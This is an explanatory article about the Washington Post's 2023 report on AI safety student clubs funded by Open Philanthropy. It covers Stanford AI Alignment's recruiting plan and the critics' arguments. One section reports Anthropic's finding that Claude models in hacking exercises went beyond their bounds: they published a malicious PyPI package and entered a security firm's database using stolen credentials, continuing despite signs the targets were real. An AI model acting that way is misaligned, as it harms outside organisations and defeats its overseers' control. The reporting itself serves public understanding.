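# The Washington Post's 2023 report on AI safety student groups at elite universities

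## What the article reported

On 5 July 2023 the Washington Post published "How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse," a feature by Nitasha Tiku about university clubs that prepare students for careers in preventing a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). The subheading read "A billionaire-backed movement is recruiting college students to fight killer AI" and included a comparison to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bomb. The Anchorage Daily News reprinted the full text. Tiku's main claim was that rich donors from the technology industry, and one foundation above all, were paying to build a supply of young people who would put the danger of rogue AI ahead of other threats.

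AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent harm from AI. Tiku's article mostly uses the term more narrowly, to mean preventing catastrophe from systems more advanced than those of 2023. AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. (Tiku explains it more loosely, as embedding human ethics into AI systems.) An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In the scenario Tiku outlines, an AI need not be conscious or hostile to cause extinction, because it could pursue some goal, even one as dull as making paper clips, so single-mindedly that people die out.

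Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement whose members try to find out what helps others most and then do it. Its early advocates urged graduates of top universities to take well-paid jobs and give much of the money away, for instance to buy mosquito nets against malaria. The movement overlapped from the start with technology circles interested in futurism, and over the years AI displaced global poverty near the top of its priorities. Some members adopted longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Tiku writes that "extreme practitioners" hold a strong version of this view, putting people who may live millions of years from now before those suffering today.

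The foundation at the center of the story is Open Philanthropy, later renamed Coefficient Giving. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

### From a Stanford course to a network of clubs

Tiku begins with Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change. In 2018 he helped develop a freshman class on preventing human extinction with Steve Luby, an epidemiologist and professor of medicine. They chose to cover pandemics, extreme climate change and nuclear winter, and added advanced AI. Edwards expected students to worry about AI-powered surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but found that some cared more about an AI that might match human intelligence and destroy mankind, a risk Tiku calls "purely hypothetical."

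The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative grew out of the class, as Founders Pledge explains in *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. It opened on 15 May 2020 and has run a summer research program for undergraduates as well as talks and discussions, according to the EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. Tiku writes that Open Philanthropy gave Luby and Edwards more than $1.5 million to launch the Initiative, and that it supports student research in AI safety. This makes the Initiative look more devoted to AI than it was. The foundation's grant text, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, describes the purpose as educating students about global catastrophic risks in general, and Founders Pledge lists a biosecurity reading group alongside the one on AI. Students also played a larger part in founding the Initiative than the article suggests. In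 *Meet the Team*, Stanford EA, the university's EA club, credits its own members with founding it.

The article also reported that AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe within a year and a half, including Harvard, MIT, Georgia Tech, Columbia and New York University. The groups taught students machine learning and helped them find jobs at AI start-ups or at nonprofits in the field. Many of their leaders received a stipend of as much as $80,000 a year from a new Open Philanthropy fellowship. The size of the network is unclear. Elsewhere Tiku writes that the foundation had supported "dozens" of such clubs around the country in the past year, and she does not reconcile that with the figure of about 20 campuses on two continents.

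Her main example is Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA) and its founder Gabriel Mukobi, who was 23 and had graduated that June. Mukobi first heard about the idea of extinction by AI as a sophomore on a gap year during the pandemic, when his cause was animal welfare, and he found it hard to believe. He then joined Stanford's EA club, and by 2022 AI progress had made the warnings more credible to him. That summer he announced SAIA in a blog post with a drawing of a tree, which represented his plan to recruit students broadly and guide the most promising toward careers. The group ran a for-credit seminar, and by the time of the article 100 students had completed its introductory and intermediate discussion courses. Mukobi wanted to make Stanford a hub for the field and thought it lagged behind Berkeley, where younger faculty members already worked on alignment.

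Tiku reported that Mukobi joined the EA club, but on his forum profile he described himself as its co-president and wrote that he was starting the alignment group out of it. In *The Tree of Life*, his announcement of the group, he aimed to make it far more effective than Stanford EA at alignment field-building, which means bringing people, money and institutions into the field. A reporter determined to present the AI safety clubs as an offshoot of EA could have emphasized these details, but Tiku left them out.

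The article discusses EA's scandals, including the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and one of the movement's largest donors. Another involved Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) was standard reading in EA circles. In January 2023, a decades-old message surfaced in which he asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur in an example. Bostrom apologized for the slur but, in Tiku's words, "little else." SAIA stopped giving away the book after reading the message. Mukobi, who identifies as biracial, called the message "sus" and regarded it as Bostrom's failure rather than the movement's.

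Tiku also reports that students in reading groups got free copies of *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, read the latest alignment papers, and adjusted their "P(doom)," a personal estimate of the probability that advanced AI ends badly. Edwards noticed that writers on the movement's online forums revised their texts in response to comments, which made the forums a kind of peer review without academic experts.

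The last part covers the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, signed an open letter in March 2023 that called on the industry to pause, and in May another pioneer, Geoffrey Hinton, left Google to warn about AI. Mukobi began to hear students discuss AI safety in the halls of Stanford's computer science building. Luby had reordered his AI lessons to emphasize the imminent risks. Edwards still considered climate change the bigger threat but now saw room for thinking about AI safety too. The article ends with his news that a new postdoctoral fellow would lead a class on alignment in the computer science department, and that it would be "a regular Stanford class." *About This Course* (2024) describes a similar course taught that winter as, to its teacher's knowledge, only the fifth at a major university. All but one of the earlier four were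 less than six months old.

### What the reporting rests on

Tiku examined one campus, Stanford, in depth, and quoted six people from interviews or statements. Edwards, Luby and Mukobi were from Stanford, and Mike Levine spoke for Open Philanthropy. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, objected that the movement draws attention from existing harms. Shazeda Ahmed, a Princeton researcher, commented on how the movement spreads its ideas. The first four had some connection to Open Philanthropy's money, including Edwards, the article's most persistent doubter and one of the Initiative's two directors.

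The written evidence consists mainly of Mukobi's blog post, two of his emails to Stanford mailing lists, and a 2016 blog post by Holden Karnofsky, whom Tiku identifies as co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. These are good sources for how a club advertised itself and what its founder hoped to achieve, but they cannot show how the clubs affected the people who joined. Tiku gives no figures on where members ended up, and she doesn't quote any students who turned the club down or left it, or any organizers from other universities. The headline has the least support. A hundred students who finished a discussion course are a small share of Stanford's students, and hardly evidence that the school itself was fixated on anything.

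Aaron Gertler, who worked at Open Philanthropy, said on the Effective Altruism Forum that Tiku had given the organization a chance to respond before publication. He thanked her for this, but thought some of her figures for stipends and expenses needed context.

### How readers in the movement judged it

That discussion began on the day of publication, when Lizka (2023) summarized the piece in *Washington Post article about EA university groups* and reminded readers to stay civil. Nathan Young found the article "within tolerance." He would quibble with some details, but he did not think it was egregiously unfair, and he thought the tone was fairly supportive. Jeff Kaufman disagreed about the tone, which he placed about 40 percent of the way from "unsupportive" to "supportive." He read the article as an attempt to present the facts accurately in unsupportive language. He cited the word "enthralled,"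 the phrase "dorm-room musings," and the repeated stress on how theoretical the danger was. He granted that the ending was positive, but suspected that the aim was mostly to stir up controversy.

Lizka remarked that journalists generally do not choose their own headlines. Linch agreed but called this a distraction, since people who complain about a bad headline care about the headline, not who at the newspaper wrote it. James Herbert asked ChatGPT to analyze the article's sentiment. The answer can be ignored because it quotes phrases such as "legitimate field" that do not appear in the reprinted text.

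These are the opinions of a handful of people inside the movement, and some of Kaufman's examples are better than others. He argued that extinction from any of Edwards's preferred threats is as hypothetical as extinction from AI. He is right about extinction, but pandemics and climate change are already happening, so Tiku's contrast has some basis. He also thought the Bostrom affair had little to do with the subject, but SAIA, the club Tiku was writing about, had been handing out Bostrom's book and stopped because of the message.

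Kaufman's complaint about Karnofsky is easier to test because it depends on dates. Tiku introduces Karnofsky's 2016 post by noting that his wife and brother-in-law co-founded the AI company Anthropic and previously worked at OpenAI. Kaufman objected that the post is older than these conflicts of interest. Karnofsky announced on 6 May 2016, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI risk would become a major priority. His post giving the reasons, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, appeared by late June and is probably the one Tiku used. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei in August 2017 and she joined OpenAI in 2018, according to the encyclopedia entry *Daniela Amodei*. Mathews and Goldman (2025) report in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband to work on the company’s AI* that she and her brother Dario left OpenAI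 in late 2020 to found Anthropic.

Kaufman is therefore right about the marriage and about Anthropic, but the personal ties did follow quickly. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for a $30 million grant to OpenAI and disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei. He also shared a house with Dario, who was by then an OpenAI researcher and a technical adviser to the foundation. Karnofsky mentioned technical advisers in his 2016 post but didn't name them, so the post doesn't establish how close he and the Amodeis were when he made the decision.

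The connection was still worth reporting in an article about 2023. By then the foundation was funding clubs that steered students toward AI safety jobs, some of them at AI companies, and the wife of its co-chief executive was president of one such company. Readers could not count on the foundation to disclose such ties. According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it had generally stopped publishing them in August 2017. Tiku's mistake, if it is one, was to attach the connection to a 2016 decision, which makes it seem like a motive for that decision.

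Kaufman missed another problem in the same passage. Tiku writes that the foundation set out to build a pipeline of young people who would enter top companies and "agitate for change from the inside." Karnofsky does list "pipeline building" among his plans in the 2016 post, but he means programs such as fellowships that would produce more people versed in both machine learning and its risks. He doesn't propose agitating inside companies. The closest match is the OpenAI grant, through which Open Philanthropy hoped that working closely with a leading company would increase safety work there and improve safety researchers' career options.

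### What became of Mukobi, SAIA and the class

By spring 2024 Mukobi was a research fellow at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, and was about to start a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. Stanford AI Alignment still had a page on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026. The group's stated mission was to speed students into AI safety careers. The class that Edwards promised is very probably CS120, "Introduction to AI Safety." The postdoctoral fellow Max Lamparth created it with Luby and Edwards among his advisers, according to Stanford University's *Max Lamparth*. Most sessions in the autumn 2024 syllabus cover technical problems of existing systems, such as robustness and interpretability, and the syllabus includes a note to students that white men in rich countries wrote much of the literature on existential risk (Stanford University, 2024).

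## The case for the student groups and the case against them

### Why the foundation paid for clubs

In the summer of 2022, a year before Tiku's article, Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy explained why the foundation was funding club leaders through a new program, the University Organizer Fellowship. They said the foundation had plenty of money for longtermist projects, including AI safety, and possibly not much time to spend it, but was short of people who wanted to do the work. If a club led even a few able students to spend their careers on the problem, paying its organizer would be cheap.

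Zabel also explained why a foundation that already supported EA clubs should pay for clubs about AI safety alone. Most people in longtermist work had come to it through EA's philosophical reasoning, and they recruited others the same way. She doubted that people who first met the problem as a set of facts about a dangerous technology would recruit in such a roundabout way. Many people already think human extinction would be terrible, "no fancy philosophy needed," and some of them would get little from an EA club. She added that good pay for organizers would look less odd in an AI safety club, because people associate the field with a high-paying industry and the club does not claim to be the best possible use of money.

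Her main evidence was a survey of people working on the projects the foundation valued most. Respondents divided up the credit for being on their career path. EA groups received 6 to 7 percent of the credit given to EA and related sources, such as organizations and pieces of writing. Student groups accounted for about two thirds to three quarters of that share, or roughly 4 to 5 percent of all the credit given to these sources.

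That figure leaves out parents, professors and everything else outside EA that shapes a career. It is also an average. Bergal and Zabel report that a fairly large fraction of respondents gave a lot of credit to a university group, so the clubs probably mattered a great deal to some and little to the rest. Whether 4 or 5 percent is a good return depends on what the clubs cost compared with the other sources, but Zabel kept the foundation's estimates private because they were rough and partly sensitive.

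The survey cannot show what would have happened without the clubs. It covered only people who had ended up in the field, so it missed students who joined a group and drifted away, and a respondent who credits a club might have found the same career through a book. The figure also covers EA groups, and clubs devoted to AI safety were still rare in 2022. The foundation had assessed 78 organizers and offered money to 47, so it could have run a better test by comparing students at campuses where it did and did not offer funding. Even that comparison would have made the program look more effective than it was, because the foundation had picked the organizers it thought best.

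Zabel also noted that some groups had been far more successful than others, even among top universities, and took this as a sign that good organizers matter a lot. She estimated that raising organizers' pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth the money if it made a group 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong rather than middling. But universities differ in other ways, such as the size of their computer science departments, and she gave no evidence that organizers explain the gap. She described the spending as "an experiment worth trying for a few years."

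Both authors listed risks. Generous pay might attract people who did not share the foundation's goals, results would be hard to measure, and the spending might look frivolous. Bergal was wary of ambitious organizers who understood the subject poorly and could misrepresent it to many people. These doubts concerned how to run the program, and neither author considered whether the clubs might draw students away from more urgent problems.

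Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesperson, said in Tiku's article that the risks of advanced AI had received too little attention, partly because people saw them as speculative. He compared them with pandemics, which many people also regarded as theoretical until the coronavirus. The comparison is a good argument for preparing early, since nobody can train a field's worth of experts in the middle of a disaster. It is a weaker argument that AI is such a danger, because epidemiologists had earlier pandemics to study and no AI has come near to wiping out humanity. Mukobi made a more technical argument, telling Stanford students that safety does not come by default and that "nobody even knows how to do this yet."

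### The critics' case

AI ethicists research present harms of AI, such as discrimination and surveillance, and advocate against them. Timnit Gebru and other ethicists argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from calls to remedy these harms. "The conversation is just hijacked," Gebru told Tiku. The ethicists pointed to racist algorithms that help decide who gets a mortgage and to AI models that use artists' work without payment.

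The charge is strongest as an argument about limited time. Legislators, journalists and students can only work on so many things, and harms with known victims and available remedies have a good claim to come first. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who also commented in Tiku's article, made this argument in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview with her and three other critics. She said that policymakers who listen to people with speculative worries lose time they could spend on problems for which others have already proposed solutions that governments could test.

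Edwards objected that comments on the movement's forums took the place of expert review. He enjoyed the writing there, but described "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out." He had recently served on the United Nations' main climate panel, which has a slower process for settling what a field believes. Student clubs make this problem worse because they teach from this literature. Club leaders could use the "AI Safety Fundamentals" curriculum, for instance, which an OpenAI employee developed.

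Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton turned such complaints into a study, *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which the journal *First Monday* published in 2024. According to Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, they began in spring 2022 by reading the founding texts on existential risk and tracing their links to longtermism and EA. They then identified the research, fellowships and institutions that funders were paying for. They aimed to describe the field's "epistemic culture," the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina's term for the habits by which a community produces and spreads knowledge.

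Ahmed and her coauthors found that the AI safety community has four parts that support one another. Online forums and career advisers, such as the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, recruit newcomers and direct them to jobs. Forecasters predict when AI will pass certain tests, and when a system beats the forecast, some in the field take it as a reason to spend more on safety. Researchers work on the problems the community considers important, and prizes of up to $1 million introduce those problems to outsiders, sometimes through academic conferences. Ahmed accepts that many newcomers have no attachment to EA, but they still pass through institutions shaped by EA's ideas, and she fears an "epistemic monoculture" that crowds out other views.

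The study's method, reading texts and following grants, can show that a network exists and how its ideas travel, but not that the ideas are wrong, since true beliefs also spread through conferences, fellowships and prizes. The study deliberately leaves out AI ethics and other neighboring communities, so it cannot show whether AI safety is unusually closed. Its own peer review was also rather friendly. The editors of the special issue told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers, after reviewers elsewhere had objected to their criticism of the computing community. That may have been a reasonable response to unfair reviews, but it resembles what Edwards disliked about the forums.

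In 2026 Ahmed was a postdoctoral scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, and was no less critical than before. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she worries about philanthropists who pay for journalism fellowships in major newsrooms, and says that about a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety. She also says that the belief that artificial general intelligence (AI that would outperform humans at most tasks) is the way to solve all social problems attracts far more money than work on everyday harms. She is very likely right, but most of that money pays for building AI, so it is weak evidence about safety clubs.

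The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also objected, because he and other AI enthusiasts thought that exaggerated fears would slow the technology down. A defender of the clubs cannot satisfy both him and Gebru, since she wanted more action against the harms of existing AI and he feared too much interference with AI in general.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Aaron Gertler answered the distraction charge for Open Philanthropy in the discussion that Lizka opened. He compared AI to sea level rise, arguing that nobody thinks concern about a large rise distracts from today's storms. He and Levine also said that present and future harms both arise because AI systems fail to behave as their designers intend. Some of the same safeguards might therefore work against both, and people in AI safety and AI ethics would be "pulling in the same direction."

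The climate analogy works because one remedy, cutting emissions, reduces both the near and the distant harm. This is only partly true of AI. A lending model that unintentionally picks up racial bias from old data fits the foundation's description well. But a company that trains a model on artists' work without paying them usually does so deliberately, as does a government that uses AI to watch its citizens. Better alignment could make such systems more reliably do what their owners intend, which would not help the artists or the citizens.

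Defenders of the reply could define AI safety broadly enough to include every harm from AI. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini examine the view that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI belongs to the field. They find it appealing but argue that it is in tension with how AI safety researchers and organizations think and talk about their work.

The research literature gives the foundation some support. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers in AI ethics and 1,780 in AI safety. Both fields study systems that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Their texts have also grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved toward ethics, although AI writing tools may account for some of this. Other subjects appear almost only in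 the ethics papers, including management of workers by algorithm, the lack of any appeal against automated decisions, and data collection without consent, so the two fields can hardly be working toward the same goals on these subjects.

None of this settles whether attention to extinction reduces attention to other harms. Researchers could check whether news coverage of discrimination and surveillance fell below its earlier trend after extinction became a major story in 2023. An experiment could test whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about bias. Legislatures are also worth studying because their time is limited. Hendrix mentions that Senator Chuck Schumer, at one of his forums on AI, went around the room asking participants for their P(doom). That took time from other subjects, but talk of doom may also have drawn in senators who would otherwise have ignored AI. Counting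 hearings and bills on each kind of harm before and after 2023 would help separate these effects.

Whether AI ethics lost money depends on where the money would have gone otherwise. Gebru is right about funding if universities, agencies or donors moved funds from AI ethics to work on extinction risk. But if Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna would have given the same money to malaria prevention or pandemic research, AI ethics lost nothing. Neither side offered evidence on this in 2023. The charge is more plausible for legislators' and journalists' time than for the foundation's own grants, but it remains unproven for both.

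### Forums in place of journals

Edwards's objection has held up better. The AI publication Transformer gets most of its funding from the foundation that paid for the clubs, yet its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* largely agrees with him. Many researchers value speed and publish first on the forum LessWrong, where they get detailed comments quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, said that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

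The drawback is that people who share an outlook end up checking one another's work. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety "reinvent" existing methods. Another group of researchers warned that most papers on "scheming," in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, come from a small, overlapping set of authors who may read too much into their results. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided ordinary academic venues. A common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

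Still, Edwards was comparing the forums with peer review at its best. Transformer describes peer review in computer science as slow and often poor, and some overworked reviewers leave the reviewing to ChatGPT. Researchers throughout machine learning post papers online before anyone has reviewed them. Universities have also taken up AI safety since 2023, so academics are no longer as excluded as Edwards feared. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, the field still lacks a peer-reviewed conference of its own.

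Conventional papers do not solve the problem by themselves. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to disprove its central claim. The evidence is thin because Navaie rated all ten papers alone, did not rate papers from other parts of AI for comparison, and was proposing a code of practice to fix the problem he found. But if the pattern holds, it matters especially for student clubs, because a beginner cannot easily tell a well-tested result from a popular one.

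### "Purely hypothetical" in 2026

Tiku called the danger "purely hypothetical." Edwards was firmer about whether AI could take over all the computers it would need to end humanity. He said it was "not happening," because there were too many humans in the loop and would be for 20 or 30 years.

Extinction is still hypothetical, but AI systems have now broken into real companies against their developers' wishes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models did so during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number so that it could register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email service and used it to publish a malicious package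 on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Its researchers later reran Mythos 5 from points in the record, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model's behavior barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September, the company had changed its view and concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to do harm to finish a task.

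This has something in common with the paper-clip story, but the differences are large. Anthropic found no coordination between models, no goals beyond the exercises and no attempts to hide. One model stopped its attack when it realized that its target was real, although in most reruns it kept going. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The behavior is therefore rare in practice and less common in newer models, but Anthropic has not eliminated it, and its tests before release failed to reveal how serious it was.

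Edwards's conclusion has held up better than his reason for it. He was counting on humans to step in, but in these cases, three years after he spoke, the model ran for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time with no human intervening between its actions. Anthropic did not discover the earliest incident, from January, until it went through overlooked transcripts in August. Still, breaking into a handful of organizations is very far from controlling all the computers needed to end humanity, and nothing in the assessment shows that a model could do that.

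In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but asked for no redactions.

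This judgment gives no probability of extinction, a much more extreme outcome than catastrophe, and it applies to one company's models in one summer. It favors the skeptics in the short term, since METR did not think the models of July 2026 were likely to cause a catastrophe. But the clubs prepare students to deal with more capable systems, so they have the stronger case in the longer term. If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, METR's judgment becomes less reassuring as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

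A skeptic can fairly add that METR has close ties to the people whose claims it checks. Transformer reports that its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and that it has hired people from organizations with ties to EA. The break-ins happened to outside organizations that Anthropic had to notify, so the evidence for them doesn't rest on METR's judgment. But the estimate of catastrophic risk does, and it is the kind of claim Edwards wanted independent experts to examine.

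## The dispute over how students were recruited

### Mukobi's plan for Stanford

Stanford's EA club was already recruiting for AI safety before SAIA existed, but by spring 2022 its organizers knew they were failing to reach some interested students. When they emailed campus lists about a dinner with a speaker on AI alignment, students they had never met turned up. Some had heard of the club's introductory EA course and decided not to apply. Some people also felt at times that the club was only about AI. The organizers decided to split off a group that could reach students, as Mukobi put it, "without the direct EA association."

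His plan for the group, "The Tree of Life," rests on seven assumptions. He assumed that alignment is short of talented people, that many university students would be good at it, and that many of them aren't working on it simply because they have never come across it. He also assumed that EA clubs were not the best way to reach them, because alignment work "does not require an EA mindset" and some aspects of EA put students off. The other three assumptions are that students who care about the problem often lack skills, confidence or a mentor, that individual meetings help them, and that people get more done after telling their peers what they intend to do.

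A longer mailing list won't help much if most students hear the argument and find it unconvincing. The strangers at the dinners are some evidence for Mukobi's view that students stay away because they haven't heard it, although a few may have come for the food.

To reach students early in the term, organizers would write to school-wide lists and to clubs for AI, policy and entrepreneurship, and ask professors for a few minutes at the start of class. Mukobi's draft invitation, which he called placeholder text, warned that advanced AI could arrive within the students' lifetimes and would probably turn out badly by default. Students who came would watch an introductory talk of about 20 minutes, discuss it, learn which skills the field needed and sign up for a reading group.

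The plan is built on reading groups, which would teach a standard curriculum on alignment or AI governance and test whether students suited the work. Mukobi expected a significant number to leave, mainly because they would realize they didn't want to work in AI safety, and he didn't mind that. But he didn't want to lose promising students because they were busy, got bored or felt out of place. His remedies included reminders, snacks, groups matched by background, and a shared spreadsheet where each member posted a question after doing the reading.

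Students who finished, were still interested and seemed promising to the organizers would become core members and enter the trunk. The group would then try to keep them and do "everything we can to get you an impactful job." They would have regular one-to-one meetings with an organizer or someone in the field, weekly work sessions where they announced their goals, and invitation-only retreats. The branches are the professional contacts they would make on leaving. Mukobi hoped former members would return as mentors and pass on job openings.

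Mukobi gave a rough example of an organizer's workload. In 10 hours a week, an organizer could lead two reading groups of eight students each (4 hours), hold five half-hour individual meetings (2.5 hours) and run one event (3.5 hours). One organizer could support 16 readers and 5 core members this way, and four could support 64 and 20. The example leaves out recruiting before each term, which he considered most of the critical work. He also advised against the plan for newer communities without an established EA group or at least four part-time organizers, so a group meant to reach students beyond EA would often need EA's help to get started.

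His main measure of success was the number of students who entered impactful alignment careers and would not have done so without the group. He wanted to balance it with judgments of how skilled those students were, how strong the community was and the group's reputation at Stanford. These additions are sensible, but a student who studied the arguments carefully and rejected them would still not count toward the main measure.

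### The sentence about professors

Tiku's article quotes Mukobi as writing that "we'll prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors." It omits the rest of his sentence. In parentheses, he made an exception for asking professors to let the group speak briefly at the start of a class. He also said the policy would apply only until the group had "a more solid reputation," and perhaps until people working on alignment and people working to make AI more powerful were less divided.

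The cut makes SAIA's plan look more secretive than it was. A reader of the article could easily think the group meant to avoid faculty, when it planned to recruit in their classrooms. The time limit is a weaker defense of Mukobi, since he set no date and a young club can always benefit from a better reputation. The full sentence is still open to criticism, because the "unaligned" professors, those who doubt that alignment is worth working on, are the people best placed to tell a beginner what is wrong with the argument for it. Edwards had a similar worry about the forums.

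Tiku also changes the meaning of "reputational hazards." Mukobi meant the risk of building a public alignment community among people who think the work is not worth doing. Tiku first uses the phrase for working in a field "some consider sketchy," which is fairly close, but then applies it to the movement's association with EA and other controversial figures and ideas, which Mukobi does not mention in that passage. She could have made the point about EA more fairly by quoting his wish, near the top of the same post, to recruit without the EA association.

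The plan is also problematic as evidence because SAIA departed from parts of it. On 15 June 2023, Mukobi added a note at the top of his post saying that SAIA had finished a successful first year but had "diverged significantly from some of the plans." He didn't specify which ones. Tiku's article appeared 20 days later and does not mention the note, so her readers could not know that the tree was partly out of date.

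### What the organizers did and why

Mukobi's emails to Stanford's student lists are better evidence of what the group did. In September 2022 he advertised its student-led seminar, promising that well-designed AI could free the world from disease and poverty and warning that failure could mean "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment." In spring 2023, after Bengio signed the pause letter, Mukobi wrote that AI progress was outpacing safety. He hyperlinked the words of one sentence to recent warnings, including an op-ed, a tweet and a video. Tiku found him more measured in conversation than in his emails.

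She points out that the September email did not mention EA or longtermism. The objection is that students should know which movement is behind an invitation so they can judge it. Mukobi answered that students don't need EA's philosophy to work on alignment. Zabel, who had made the same argument for the foundation, also thought groups without EA's associations might "avoid some optics concerns," so image was part of the motive.

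On balance, the omission seems acceptable in a first email. Mukobi openly stated the strangest part of his case, human extinction, and a student can assess that claim without knowing the history of EA. Keeping quiet about EA would be harder to defend once the group was inviting people to retreats and advising them on careers. Mukobi's plan doesn't include a step where organizers explain the group's connection to EA.

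Free food is the least troubling of the practices. The email offered boba tea to anyone who came to a 30-minute introduction, and the plan described an audience "captive with free food and books for an hour." The phrase is unfortunate, but Mukobi wanted to make it easy for students to attend before their schedules filled up, and free tea would change few people's views on human extinction. Free books deserve more thought, because a copy of *The Precipice* gives a newcomer several hundred pages on one side of the question. A group that wanted to be fair could also give away a critic's book.

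The seminar's course credit suggests that the university vouches for the content, but students led the class and had taken a position on a disputed subject. Tiku hints at this problem by noting that neither students nor outside experts would teach the new alignment course. Mukobi did not propose credit in his plan, but he worried that promising students would drop out because they were too busy, and credit would make it easier for them to stay. Having a faculty member check that the reading list included serious objections would address most of the complaint.

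Selecting students by commitment is a more serious problem. At each stage of Mukobi's plan, students who doubt the argument are more likely to leave, so those who remain hear more and more agreement. They may mistake this agreement for a conclusion everyone reached by thinking hard. The plan also let some students who already intended to work on alignment skip the reading group.

Organizers have limited hours, though, and it would be odd to coach people for a career they don't want. Mukobi also wanted to select for altruism and concern about safety, because teaching students about powerful AI might inspire some to build it. He argued that the group would be worthwhile even if it produced as many capabilities researchers as safety researchers, because far more people already worked on capabilities and one more would make less difference there than in safety. This is plausible, but he offered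 no figures.

Tiku also mentions expenses-paid workshops. The Global Challenges Project ran three-day events for students on reducing existential risk, and told visitors to its website that they were "right to be skeptical of these claims." It is less clear whether a student can stay skeptical through three days among believers, and the sharpest doubts about that came from within EA.

### Criticism from inside the movement

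A month after Tiku's article, Banerjee explained in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023) why he had resigned as president of Columbia University's EA club. Three months after joining, he had flown to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat. Nearly everyone at the retreat told him AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home believing it. He later decided he had been fooled. He argued that newcomers at a retreat hear confident claims about subjects they don't know, have no time to check them, and feel awkward about disagreeing.

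As president, he did much the same to others. At the end of one introductory course, he asked five participants to name the most pressing problem. Two chose global health, one chose climate change and two chose AI safety. He urged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences and workshops, though neither had a background in AI. He did not follow up with the other three. He also ran a retreat for students from four universities and felt he had failed because he hadn't convinced any of the students to take EA seriously.

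The replies to *University EA Groups Need Fixing* are divided. One commenter thought two people out of five was poor evidence of groupthink. Another asked whether people also need a background in climate science before prioritizing climate change. An organizer at the University of Waterloo recognized none of the problems and suggested only Columbia's club needed fixing, while a former organizer elsewhere described an almost identical experience. Banerjee himself suspected he was overestimating discussion leaders' influence, since the students who became most involved had often already held similar views.

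The most informative reply came from the head of the university groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports EA clubs. She wrote that roughly the most common reason for turning down a group was that its organizers agreed with the ideas without understanding them or the main arguments around them. Because she had seen many applications, this is much better evidence than one student's story. She defended retreats because they give people time to think about big questions and show them others who have acted on the answers. But she found her own first retreats intense, often felt she didn't belong, and was glad to return to a community that would argue with her.

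Banerjee's complaint about EA clubs partly supports Mukobi's decision to separate from one. Columbia's course began with charity and ended with AI, so students who came to help the poor could find themselves in a group that cared mostly about extinction. Students who join an AI safety club at least know the subject from the start. One commenter on Banerjee's post wanted AI safety to have its own movement for a similar reason. He also said that a club can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions, which is the weakness in Mukobi's main measure.

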